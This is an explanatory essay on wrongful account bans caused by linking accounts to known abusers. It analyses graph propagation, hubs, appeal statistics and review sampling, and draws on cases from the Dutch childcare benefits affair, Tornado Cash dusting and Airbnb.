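Real accounts also have genuine links to family, colleagues and classmates, and these links lower the threshold. Suppose every account belongs to a household of four linked accounts. A false link to one member then connects the whole household, so a household has four times as many chances to merge with another as a single account would. The threshold falls from one false link per account to one per household, or 0.25 per account. With 0.2 false links per account, the average account is in a cluster of 20, compared with 1.25 if everyone lived alone.

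In practice, false links aren't random either, because many come from hubs, which are features or accounts with a very large number of connections. If 50,000 strangers use one university network and the software links every pair of them, it creates about 1.25 billion false links. Across 100 million accounts, that averages 25 links per account, far above the threshold. Yet if these are the only false links, they join those 50,000 accounts into one cluster and don't affect any others.

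The danger comes from people who connect several hubs. A student might use the university network in the morning, a café's wifi at lunch and a mobile network on the way home. If the software links accounts through all three, she connects the university to thousands of people who have never been there. Polonium's giant cluster formed in a similar way, because each computer contains many popular files. The threshold is therefore a useful warning, but a provider has to build its own clusters to learn how large they are.

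Hubs affect each method differently. Grouping all connected accounts puts all 50,000 users of a network in the same cluster as one offender. A random walk gives each user a tiny share of the suspicion. Belief propagation sends the full message along every link, so with neutral priors each user would score at least 77%, even if the software ignored the links among the innocent users.

The obvious remedy is to remove the hubs. *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs* describes how removing the most connected nodes from real networks splits off many small groups and leaves a much smaller main one. Cao and colleagues also cut the links of extremely well-connected accounts before running SybilRank, because some were carefully maintained fakes with many real friends.

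But a hub can also be the evidence an investigator needs. A reseller that pays for 5,000 accounts with one card creates a hub, and so does a large employer. The number of connections can't distinguish the two, so a provider that deletes every big hub protects the employer's staff but also discards evidence of the reseller.

### When bans become new seeds

Providers use banned accounts to look for others. If they treat every ban as certain, suspicion no longer weakens with each further link from the original account.

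In the hand-worked example with neutral priors, the seed's neighbour scored 77% and the next account 66%. Suppose the provider bans every account that scores above 75% and records it as a known abuser, with the usual seed probability of 95%. The provider bans the neighbour, and when the software runs again, the next account scores at least 77% instead of 66%, so the provider bans that one too. This can continue along the whole chain without any new evidence.

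The total number of wrongful bans depends on how many more each one causes. Suppose a provider starts with 100 wrongful bans, and each leads to an average of 0.5 more. The second round adds 50, the third adds 25, and the total approaches 200. At an average of 0.9, the total approaches 1,000. At 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the provider changes its method or runs out of linked accounts.

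Chau and colleagues had a similar problem when scoring software files. When file scores directly changed computer scores, the computer scores changed too much and then caused dramatic changes in the file scores, which they call an "undesirable chain reaction". They solved it by calculating each computer's reputation with a separate formula that used both the file scores and other information about the computer. Detection then improved slightly in each of the next six rounds. This suggests that feedback can help when independent evidence limits its effect.

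An AI service can best protect against spreading errors by recording why it banned each account. An account that wrote fraudulent bank emails can serve as a seed, because its own conduct is the evidence. An account banned only for its links should keep its original score, because those links are already in the network. If the provider later finds that a seed was innocent, it can use these records to trace which bans depended on it.

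Spreading the starting weight over many seeds also helps. In SybilRank, one wrongly chosen seed receives only a small part of the total trust, but an investigation that starts from a single account lacks this protection.

### Limiting the damage

A hop limit is the easiest safeguard to apply. If each link is right 90% of the time, about 10% of the accounts found after one hop are unconnected to the seed, compared with about 25% after three hops in the earlier example. Investigators who trace stolen cryptocurrency must also decide how far to follow it.

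Limiting how many hops suspicion can spread doesn't help much against hubs, because one hop through an address shared by 50,000 people reaches all of them. A faster version of NetProbe updates only the accounts within a few hops of a new link, and it kept over 99% of the full version's accuracy in tests on artificial networks. But Chau and colleagues rejected a three-hop limit for Polonium because three hops would have reached most of the network.

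Giving common features less weight deals with hubs more directly. A provider could use an edge factor close to 0.5 for an address with 50,000 users and a much higher one for an address with four. *Guilt by Association* describes Aesop, a later malware detector that measures how strongly files are related before spreading suspicion between them. It detected 99.6% of malicious files with a false positive rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in the Polonium test. The two systems used different data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from weighting the links.

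*Integro* predicts which real users of a social network are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts, then gives those users' friendships less weight so that less trust passes to the fake accounts. Boshmaf (2016) reports that when Tuenti used it, precision was up to ten times as high as with SybilRank. An AI provider could similarly give less weight to the links of accounts that tend to connect strangers, such as accounts that log in from many public networks.

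Requiring two independent links between accounts may be the most powerful safeguard. Suppose a shared address creates an average of 10 false links per account, enough to merge almost the whole network. If only 1 in 100 of those pairs also shares a device by chance, requiring both reduces the average to 0.1 false links, and an account's cluster has about 1.1 members on average. But if the false links come from a library where people share both the address and the computers, also requiring a shared device removes almost none of them.

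The drawback is that a careful operator can escape by never letting two accounts share more than one feature. A provider that doesn't want to miss such operators can have staff follow single links, as long as they check each account's own conduct before going on to the next. In the example with 105 accounts, a reviewer who recognised every uninvolved account would reach about 9 of them instead of 26, because the search would stop at each one and not continue to that person's family and colleagues.

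## How often are linked accounts wrongly banned, and how could anyone tell?

Hop limits and similar safeguards reduce wrongful bans, but a provider still needs to know how many remain. The share of bans that are wrongful depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of all accounts that are abusive. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive. A linking rule that catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9,000 abusive accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. About 8% of the flagged accounts would be abusive.

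Now suppose that only 100 accounts are abusive, which may be closer to the real number for people planning an attack. The provider also improves the rule, cutting its false positive rate by a factor of 100, to 0.001%. The rule now flags 90 abusive accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so its precision is still about 8%. To reach 90% precision, it could flag only 10 of the almost 100 million innocent accounts.

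Investigators can avoid the low base rate by examining only accounts linked to known abusers. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 such accounts are abusive. A rule that examines their prompts, with the original 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate, flags 900 abusive accounts and 9 innocent ones, a precision of 99%. This is a strong argument for using links to decide which accounts to investigate. But the rule may be less reliable among linked accounts, because an offender's colleagues often use the same prompt templates. If the false positive rate among them is 5%, the rule flags 450 innocent accounts and its precision falls to 67%.

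A published error rate is also hard to interpret unless the company explains what it is a share of. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports the same mistakes on Facebook and Instagram as about 1 in 10 of the posts and other items Meta removed, and as fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all the posts and other items people produced. The first figure is the one that helps in judging whether a particular removal was right.

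### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans and appeals. In its July update, Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. Earlier updates go back to mid-2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
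| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. A single faulty batch of bans could also explain the whole increase in the overturn rate, from 3.3% to 10.6%, if it led to about 30,000 successful appeals.

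The periods may not be fully comparable either. When Anthropic (2025) published the 2024 figures, it described bans only as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, and it used the same wording in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In January 2026, it added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). It isn't clear whether Anthropic began counting more kinds of ban or only described them more fully.

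We can't tell from these totals how many bans depended on links. Suppose links decided 2% of the 11.4 million bans, half of those bans were wrong, and Anthropic made no other mistakes. The overall error rate would be only 1%, despite a 50% error rate among bans decided by links.

### Why the overturned share is not an error rate

A low success rate for appeals doesn't prove that bans were reckless, because most appeals would also fail if nearly everyone who appealed had broken the rules. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, calculates that nine in ten appeals failed and treats this as proof of reckless banning. It concludes that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent people than let one offender go. A high success rate wouldn't have reassured critics either, since it would have meant that Anthropic kept having to admit mistakes.

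Even if Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, the same totals fit very different error rates. If 1% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, there were 114,000 wrongful bans, and the 42,000 overturned on appeal were 37% of them. If 10% were wrong, there were 1.14 million, and the 42,000 were less than 4% of them. Without knowing how often wrongly banned people appeal, nobody can work out the error rate from these figures.

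Many wrongly banned users probably don't appeal. Someone who used a free account twice a month may switch to another chatbot. Others may try to appeal and fail. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes more than 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had been unable to appeal. Some had opened new accounts to get help, and Meta disabled those too because banned users may not open new ones. If the original ban was a mistake, the second ban is also wrongful, even though the accounts were linked correctly.

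These commenters chose to write in, so their comments can't show how common their problems are. Abusive operators often have little reason to appeal, because a reseller with thousands of accounts can replace a banned one faster than it can appeal the ban. If nobody appeals a ban, the account could have belonged to a discouraged customer or to a criminal who has switched to another account.

An overturned ban isn't always a mistake. Anthropic could decide that a user broke a rule but deserves another chance. An outside body may also rule for the user without examining what happened. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between social media users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "large number of default decisions" in users' favour because platforms did not send the centre the relevant content.

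The results of appeals also vary widely between companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms report how often they reverse their own moderation decisions after a complaint. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates an average reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, with YouTube at 9.6% and the shopping site SHEIN at 93.5%. Maynard calls this rate the closest thing in the data to a self-graded error rate, but it also depends on who complains. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the same period. Many such complaints would lower its reversal rate without making its original decisions more accurate.

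### What other companies publish

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives worldwide figures for government requests and child-safety reports but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. Its separate report on moderation in the EU for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", which describes reviewer training and an improved content classifier but gives no error rate for bans. OpenAI also counts some warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so its suspension figures include people who never lost access.

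Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chatbot. Google lets people appeal when it restricts their accounts for misusing its AI products, according to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. For advertiser accounts, a different service, Google's *We’ve significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* reports that incorrect suspensions have fallen by over 80%. Google doesn't give the number before or after, so readers can't tell how many incorrect suspensions remain.

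Meta comes closest to publishing what AI users would need. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. The estimates come from samples of the content Meta acted on, including decisions that nobody appealed. But they cover posts and other content, so they don't show how often Meta wrongly disables accounts.

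The EU requires platforms to report how well their automated moderation works, but this hasn't produced reliable comparisons. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in a new standard format. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but only 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content but 0.15% recall, meaning its software missed almost everything it was supposed to find.

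Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave ordinary content alone, so it can be close to 100% when abuse is rare. In the example with 100 million accounts and 10,000 abusers, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate. Precision and recall are much more useful, but only if the underlying records are reliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn reported about 4 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the EU's database of individual decisions contained only 150,000 of them.

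The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), so it will soon face stricter EU rules. OpenAI has to comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). More reporting would help users banned over linked accounts only if it counted those bans separately.

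### Blind review of random samples

The best way to estimate how many bans are wrong is to check a random sample of them, whether or not the users appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes such a method for content. Reviewers look at samples of items that Meta has acted on and label each one as violating or not. Two people may check the same item, with a third settling disagreements. Meta reports the result with a range to show the uncertainty.

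An AI provider could do the same for accounts. It should sample link-based bans separately, because a general sample might contain very few. It should also mix in accounts it never banned, without telling reviewers which are which, because reviewers who know that every account was banned may expect to find guilt.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 independent cases, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, each ban would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be:

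0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

If reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If reviewers instead find 30 errors in 300 cases, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7–14%.

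Finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 bans would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that few accounts are wrongly banned. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were mistaken, that would be 114,000 accounts.

The provider has to define an error before anyone can count them. In the design firm where only Marta invented reviews, a reviewer would find no errors by checking whether all ten accounts share a card, but at least eight by checking whether each account holder did anything wrong. The second check is the right one for a ban that accuses someone of misuse. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country needs a different test, since it may be correct even if the user did nothing else wrong.

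Reviewers can also all make the same mistake. When Meta improved its reviewers' training in late 2025, the measured share of nudity and sexual content on Instagram appeared to rise because reviewers labelled the samples differently, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A change in labelling could also make the rate of wrongful bans appear to change, so a provider should have new reviewers recheck some old cases.

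### What happens when reviewers see the link first?

A link to a banned account can influence how a reviewer reads an account's prompts. Suppose a file begins "linked to a banned scam account" and then lists twenty requests for friendly messages to strangers. The reviewer may suspect a romance scam, but without that first line might have thought of a dating profile or a short story.

The provider may believe it has two independent reasons for the ban, the link and a human's judgement of the prompts. If the judgement came mostly from the link, the provider has counted the same evidence twice, and the case looks stronger than it is. Belief propagation double-counts in much the same way when suspicion passes around a loop of linked accounts.

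One remedy is for the provider to show reviewers the account's conduct first and have them record a decision before seeing the link. They can then change the decision but have to explain why. If reviewers often switch from "innocent" to "abusive" and can cite only the link, the provider learns that the link is the main reason for many of its bans.

If the link is hidden completely, a reviewer who sees only one account from a real scam network may clear it. At the second stage, the reviewer should therefore see the other accounts' prompts and the feature that connects the accounts. Those prompts are much stronger evidence than a label marking another account as banned, because that ban could itself be a mistake.

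A provider can run an experiment to measure how labeling an account as linked to an offender affects reviewers' decisions. It gives the same innocent accounts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and falsely tells one group that each account has such a link. If the group told about links recommends banning 12% of the accounts and the other group recommends banning 2%, the false label has raised the rate of wrongful recommendations by 10 percentage points. The provider must make sure that nobody acts on the recommendations.

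OpenAI said in its 2024 report that internal experts regularly review the performance of the staff who judge violations. It didn't say whether those experts see the original decision first. If they do, they could easily repeat the mistakes they are supposed to catch.

### When 60 bans are one observation

The calculation for 300 cases assumes that mistakes about different accounts are independent. This fails when one decision removes many accounts, as in the suspension of more than 60 Claude accounts in April 2026. If 60 bans rest on one conclusion, reviewing them all provides little more evidence about the error rate than reviewing one, whether that conclusion was right or wrong.

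Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of accounts reviewed and m is the number from each cluster. The last term, ρ, measures how alike the results are within a cluster. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the bans in each cluster are always all right or all wrong. Suppose that reviewers check 300 accounts from five clusters of 60 and find no errors:

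| ρ | Effective number of cases | Approximate upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

A review that seemed to show an error rate below 1% may therefore be compatible with a rate of 45%. The provider can't estimate ρ from a sample without errors, so it would have to use past mistakes. Until it can, the cautious choice is to count each decision as one case.

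Even separate clusters may not be independent. Meta reported that a bug briefly increased its false positives by over 100% in late 2025. OpenAI had a mass suspension on July 5, 2026, which it later marked as resolved, according to a reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on its developer forum. Sampling bans throughout the year is safer than sampling them on a single day, which could miss such an event or yield almost nothing but bans from it.

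A provider should therefore sample ban decisions at random and review accounts within each. It also needs to record how many accounts each decision affected. If 99 correct decisions each ban one abuser and one mistaken decision bans 901 employees of an innocent company, only 1% of the decisions are wrong, but 90% of the banned accounts belong to innocent people. A random sample of 50 of these 100 decisions has an even chance of missing the company, so it makes sense to review every very large cluster and sample only the smaller ones.

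### Planting test accounts

Reviewers often can't be certain whether a real user is innocent. Testers can avoid this problem by planting their own accounts, since they know which ones break the rules. They might give 20 people ordinary work on the same office connection as a test account that breaks the rules, then see whether the provider bans all 21. They can also spread a harmless imitation of a scam over several accounts to see how many the provider finds.

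Such tests can measure the false positive rate and recall. But the testers decide how many of the planted accounts are abusive, as Khilar did with the simulated campaigns, so the tests can't measure precision without an estimate of the base rate.

The number of test accounts needed also quickly becomes impractical. If a provider bans none of 300 independent, innocent test accounts, its false positive rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of 100 million accounts is still a million people. Confirming the 0.001% rate in the opening example would take about 300,000 test accounts. Test accounts are much better for checking particular situations, such as a shared office or a second-hand phone. A small sample can be enough to reveal a problem there, for example if a provider bans 15 out of 20 innocent colleagues.

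Outsiders can run some tests without permission. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used it to test OpenAI's system for reporting harmful content. They didn't test bans, but the same approach could show how a provider treats linked accounts.

Secret testers may look like the people a provider is trying to catch. The CCDH researchers used a false identity and a VPN. If a provider banned 20 such accounts, it might be responding correctly to the concealment, so the test would not show whether it wrongly bans innocent colleagues. A better test would use real people with their own names and devices. A few senior staff at the provider could know about it, as long as the staff and software that decide on bans treat the accounts like any others.

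### Who chooses the cases?

A company that selects its own examples can make almost any system look accurate, even unintentionally. Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). They chose accounts with enough detail about the activity to classify the users' methods. This was sensible for a study of attackers, but it left out bans with little documentation, where mistakes are most likely. Even if all 832 bans were correct, that wouldn't show that Anthropic's other bans were correct.

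The Oversight Board's case has the same limitation. The Board upheld Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account that had threatened a journalist, but Meta had chosen the case. Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same user, two of which had posted content targeting the journalist. The Board didn't rule separately on the linked accounts, but it called on companies to publish detailed information about trends in disabling accounts.

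An outside auditor should draw a sample from the provider's complete list of bans, including those it has already reversed. If the provider could remove its known mistakes first, the audit would underestimate how often the system bans accounts wrongly. The auditor also needs the evidence available at the time of each ban, plus anything the user supplied later, to distinguish a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out to be wrong.

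The prompts that could clear someone may be deleted after 30 days, as with OpenAI's API logs. A provider could avoid losing them by selecting cases for review every week and preserving only the evidence for those cases, without keeping every customer's conversations for longer.

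## What happened when fraud investigators and online platforms relied on association?

Other organisations penalised people for their connections long before AI companies faced the problem. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best documented case, because official committees later reconstructed how suspicion of one childcare agency left hundreds of its customers in debt. Cryptocurrency services, Airbnb and Google Play have published much less about what happened to the people they blocked, but their rules are closer to those an AI company might use.

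### One childcare agency and 302 parents

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in monthly advances, which averaged about €1,000 at the time of the affair. To get this help with a childminder's fees, parents have to go through a registered agency. In 2013, the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Politicians demanded tougher action, and the tax authority, which also pays benefits, set up a team to catch "facilitators", the people who organise fraud on a large scale.

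Links work well for catching a gang. If one group files all the false claims, an investigator who connects them through a shared address is blaming the people who filed them. But the customers of a childcare agency are separate families who happen to use the same supplier.

One of the team's first cases, known as CAF 11, concerned such an agency. According to *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), the interim report of a government advisory committee, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, officials visited 16 childminders and went through the files of about ten parents. They had good reason to be suspicious, because most of the homes had no children there and some timesheets recorded childcare on February 29 in a year that wasn't a leap year.

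The tax authority then pursued all 302 parents who had used the agency or a few affiliated ones. In July 2014, it began writing to almost all of them to demand proof that they were entitled to the money. It told 244 of them that it was stopping their current payments before seeing their documents. The advisory committee concluded that the authority suspected these parents of fraud only because they were part of the CAF 11 investigation, and not because of anything they had done.

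Senior officials knew that this approach would harm innocent people. According to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), they called it the "80% wrong/20% correct" approach. In 2015, they noted that politicians should be involved in the "dilemma" of how it affected the 20%. The item stayed on their list of action points for a long time and then disappeared.

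The inquiry found no data behind the 80% figure, and the ten files could not have established it. Even if officials had picked ten parents at random and found fraud in every file, the true share could plausibly have been as low as 74%, because a 74% share would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). But the agency they were examining had already attracted complaints, and they found irregularities, which are not always fraud. Even if the 80% figure had been right, about 60 of the 302 parents would have been innocent.

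### Searching until something turns up

Parents could easily make mistakes when claiming childcare allowance, because they needed a signed contract, timesheets, invoices and proof that they had paid every bill, including their own share of the cost. The tax authority took an "all or nothing" approach, so parents could have to repay a whole year's allowance over one missing signature.

In CAF 11, officials assumed that something was wrong and that they only had to find it. If the first official found no problem in a file, a senior colleague checked it again, but nobody checked as carefully when the first official did find a problem. Officials also didn't ask parents for missing documents, because they feared parents would forge them.

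Rechecking only the files that pass makes wrongful findings more common. Suppose each official wrongly finds fault with 20% of faultless files, and their mistakes are independent. If a second official checks every file the first one passes, 36% of faultless files are wrongly faulted. If the second official instead checks the files the first one fails, and a finding of fault requires both to agree, only 4% are.

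The authority changed all but ten of the 292 allowances that CAF 11 parents had received for 2013. This was not the overwhelming proof of guilt it appeared to be, because corrections were normal for this benefit. Nationwide, fewer than 20% of childcare allowances went unchanged when the authority settled the final amount, partly because parents had to estimate their income in advance. Only 3% went unchanged in CAF 11, but officials also examined those allowances much more closely.

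The authority also had a financial reason to keep looking. It received €25 million for extra checks on benefits, on condition that it recouped the same amount every year by reducing incorrect awards.

In February 2015, the team closed its case against the agency without criminal proceedings. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee reports that investigators had found no evidence of fraud there. By then, most of the parents had already received decisions cutting their allowances. Clearing the agency did not help them, even though the agency was their only connection to a suspected fraud.

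### What it took to correct the mistake

Parents lodged 471 objections. In 235 cases, the tax authority upheld the objection or revised its decision at least in part, which is a very high rate for an organisation reviewing its own decisions. As with Anthropic's appeals, the rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. In 156 of those cases, the parent still had to repay something, €5,233 on average. Many of the rejected objections failed under the same strict rules that had caused the problem, and staff were warned in an early instruction that they could probably award almost nothing.

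The authority also took 420 days to decide half of the objections, and the slowest took 1,105 days. Parents then took 116 cases to court and won only ten, fully or partly. The courts had accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years, so their rulings against parents weren't independent evidence that the parents had done anything wrong.

After objections and appeals, parents still had to repay money on 539 of the 790 allowances in the case, a total of €2.9 million. The authority also put about a third of the parents on lists so that officials would manually check any new application they made. In 36 cases that became final, it alleged intent or gross negligence, which ruled out a personal repayment plan. Missing documents could count as a sign of either, even though the authority's staff had chosen not to ask parents for them.

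The Netherlands' highest administrative court ruled in March 2017 that the authority had stopped the payments unlawfully, and the National Ombudsman condemned its conduct that August. But ministers saw CAF 11 as an isolated case until 2019. That November, the advisory committee found "institutional bias" and recommended repaying what parents had lost, plus 25% for financial damage and €500 for each half-year of stress and uncertainty. It excluded parents with serious irregularities, since some had left bills unpaid or received their payments back from the childminder.

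The committee's final report, *Omzien in verwondering 2*, stresses that the sudden stop to payments did less harm than the biased examination that followed. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, it recommended examining 22 more files, covering about 1,800 other parents. The main conclusion of a later inquiry was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

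The Dutch case did much more harm than most account bans do, since a banned chatbot user rarely ends up thousands of euros in debt. The method of investigation applies more readily to AI services. A reseller or an employer can connect hundreds of AI users, just as the agency connected the parents, and a provider that suspects them all can search their long chat histories.

If a reviewer misreads 1 in 100 innocent conversations as a violation, and the mistakes are independent, a user with 300 innocent conversations has about a 95% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A provider that reads everything linked users have written will therefore find an apparent violation in almost every account of that size, and may take this as confirmation that the links were right. It can check by searching a random group of unlinked accounts just as thoroughly. If 90% of those also appear to contain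 a violation, finding one in a linked account is very weak evidence that the link was right.

### How much of the money is dirty?

Cryptocurrency investigators follow money instead of people. Every payment on a blockchain such as Ethereum is public, so anyone can trace stolen funds from one address to the next. But when stolen and legitimate money mix at one address, investigators can't tell them apart, because a balance in ether, Ethereum's currency, isn't made up of separate coins with their own histories. They need a rule for deciding which part of each later payment to treat as tainted.

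Imagine that a thief buys Ada's car with 3 stolen ether. Ada knows nothing about the theft. She then receives 7 ether in wages and pays a builder 4 ether from the total of 10. The builder already has 36 clean ether, and later pays an apprentice 2. Three common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Tainted ether in Ada's payment to the builder | Tainted ether Ada has left | Tainted ether in the apprentice's pay |
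|---|---|---|---|
| Taint the whole sum ("poison") | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Taint a proportional part ("haircut") | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| First coins in are the first out | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the poison rule, any contact with stolen money taints everything at the address. The builder's 36 clean ether become tainted too, so after only three payments, 3 stolen ether have led to 46 tainted ether. This is like putting every connected account in one cluster, which spreads suspicion just as quickly.

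The haircut rule keeps the tainted total at 3 ether but assigns a small share to everyone further along. After enough payments, a large part of the network holds a trace of stolen money, and a service has to decide how small a trace to ignore. The first-in-first-out rule also keeps the total at 3 and spreads it less widely, but the result depends on the order of the payments. If Ada's wages had arrived before the money for the car, the builder would have received no tainted ether and Ada would have kept all 3.

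These rules can help a court decide who should return how much, but not who did something wrong, because Ada's 3 ether would look the same if she had helped with the theft.

### Blocked for receiving a gift

In August 2022, unwanted payments from Tornado Cash got several well-known people blocked. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that lets people deposit ether and withdraw it to a different address so that outsiders can't easily connect the two. On August 8, the US Treasury sanctioned it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The sanctions barred people and companies in the US from dealing with it.

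Anyone who has paid ether into Tornado Cash can have it sent to any address, and the owner of that address can't refuse it. Someone used this to send small amounts to more than 600 addresses, which Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* calls a dust attack. Recipients included talk-show host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

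Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, then found that he could not use the website of Aave, a lending service. The site displayed an error message that his address was "associated with one or more blocked activities". A small payment from a stranger had been enough to get him blocked. Sun put it at 0.1 ether in a post quoted by ForkLog, whereas Blockworks reports 0.01 ether, or about $19.

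Aave used data from TRM Labs, a company that assesses the risk of blockchain addresses. TRM distinguishes three kinds of connection to sanctions:

- ownership: the address itself is on a sanctions list or belongs to someone who is
- counterparty: the address has dealt directly with a sanctioned one
- indirect: the money passed through several other addresses on the way

TRM lets its customers choose which of these to act on. Aave first attributed the problem to TRM's data, which identified every wallet that had dealt with Tornado Cash since the sanctions, including the dusted ones. It later clarified that the data was correct and that its own website had mishandled it. Another blocked user, Anthony Sassano, soon reported that his access was back. The block had applied to Aave's website, but people could still reach the lending software behind it in other ways.

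The exchange dYdX had a similar problem with longer chains of payments. The Block's *dYdX confirms blocking user accounts tied to Tornado Cash* quotes the exchange as saying it blocked many accounts over "even immaterial amounts" connected with the mixer. Blockworks reports that many of the account holders had never used Tornado Cash directly. dYdX's approach was close to the poison rule. It later unblocked some of the accounts.

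TRM notes that a US company can be liable for breaking sanctions even if it didn't know it was doing so, which gave these services a strong reason to block too many people. The Block's *TRM Labs says Tornado Cash action is a ‘new challenge’* (2022) describes how dusting complicated compliance with the rules. The Treasury issued guidance weeks later, and the law firm Willkie (2022) identifies the relevant part as FAQ 1078. According to Ropes & Gray, another law firm, the sanctions technically covered unsolicited payments, so recipients had to report them, but the Treasury would not make it a priority to punish late reports.

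### Which filters would have helped?

TRM offered its customers several ways to narrow their rules. For example, they could ignore dealings with Tornado Cash from before the sanctions. This protects people who used it while it was legal, but not someone like Sun, who received his payment afterwards.

Customers could also ignore small amounts. A percentage threshold would work badly, because 0.1 ether is only 0.1% of a wallet that holds 100 ether but half of one that holds 0.2. A fixed threshold treats rich and poor recipients alike, but an attacker can evade it by sending more, and a money launderer can evade it by splitting a large sum into small payments.

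Penalising only people who send money to a sanctioned address would spare recipients, who have no choice, but it would also overlook the payment that a criminal receives from Tornado Cash after laundering money through it. On the blockchain, that withdrawal looks the same as a gift from a stranger. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to consider whether the amount was worth laundering and what the recipient did with it next. TRM said it was looking for ways to help customers separate real from unsolicited exposure, but could not dismiss suspected dust without clear guidance from regulators.

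For each signal they use, AI companies should ask whether somebody else could have created it without the user's help. Anyone can sign up with a stranger's email address if the provider doesn't check who owns it. A scammer can also copy a prompt template that a teacher has published, which makes the teacher's account match the scammer's. Logging in from the teacher's own laptop is much harder. Signals that outsiders can easily fake are poor grounds for a ban, since an attacker who knew about them could fake them to get a rival banned.

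### Airbnb and the boyfriend's credit card

Airbnb bans some people because they are "closely associated" with someone it has already banned. Vice's *Airbnb Is Banning People Who Are ‘Closely Associated’ With Already-Banned Users* describes a customer named Amanda, who wanted to book a house so she could attend a cheerleading competition. She paid with the credit card of her boyfriend, who had a criminal record for what she called a white-collar charge. She had no record herself, and she told Vice that they did not share an address or a bank account.

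Amanda appealed, and two days later Airbnb upheld the ban. After Vice asked about her case, the company contacted her boyfriend to see whether he wanted to appeal. If his appeal succeeded, Airbnb would let them both back. Otherwise, she would stay banned.

The appeal considered only whether she was close to a banned person. She was openly dating one, so her own good conduct couldn't help her. The appeal could correct a false link, but not a true link that proved nothing about her.

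Airbnb confirmed in March 2023 that it removes people who are "likely to travel" with a banned user (Ritschel, 2023, *Airbnb says it may ban users who are 'likely to travel'*). Its argument is better than it may seem, because a banned person could turn up at the house even if the person who booked it has done nothing wrong. In *Could Airbnb really ban an account for no good reason?*, a consumer advocate asked Airbnb about a banned user called Vielleuse. His contact there said the company had no evidence that she was involved in illegal activity, but defended such bans as a way to protect hosts. The advocate conceded the point because a felon could ask his girlfriend to book.

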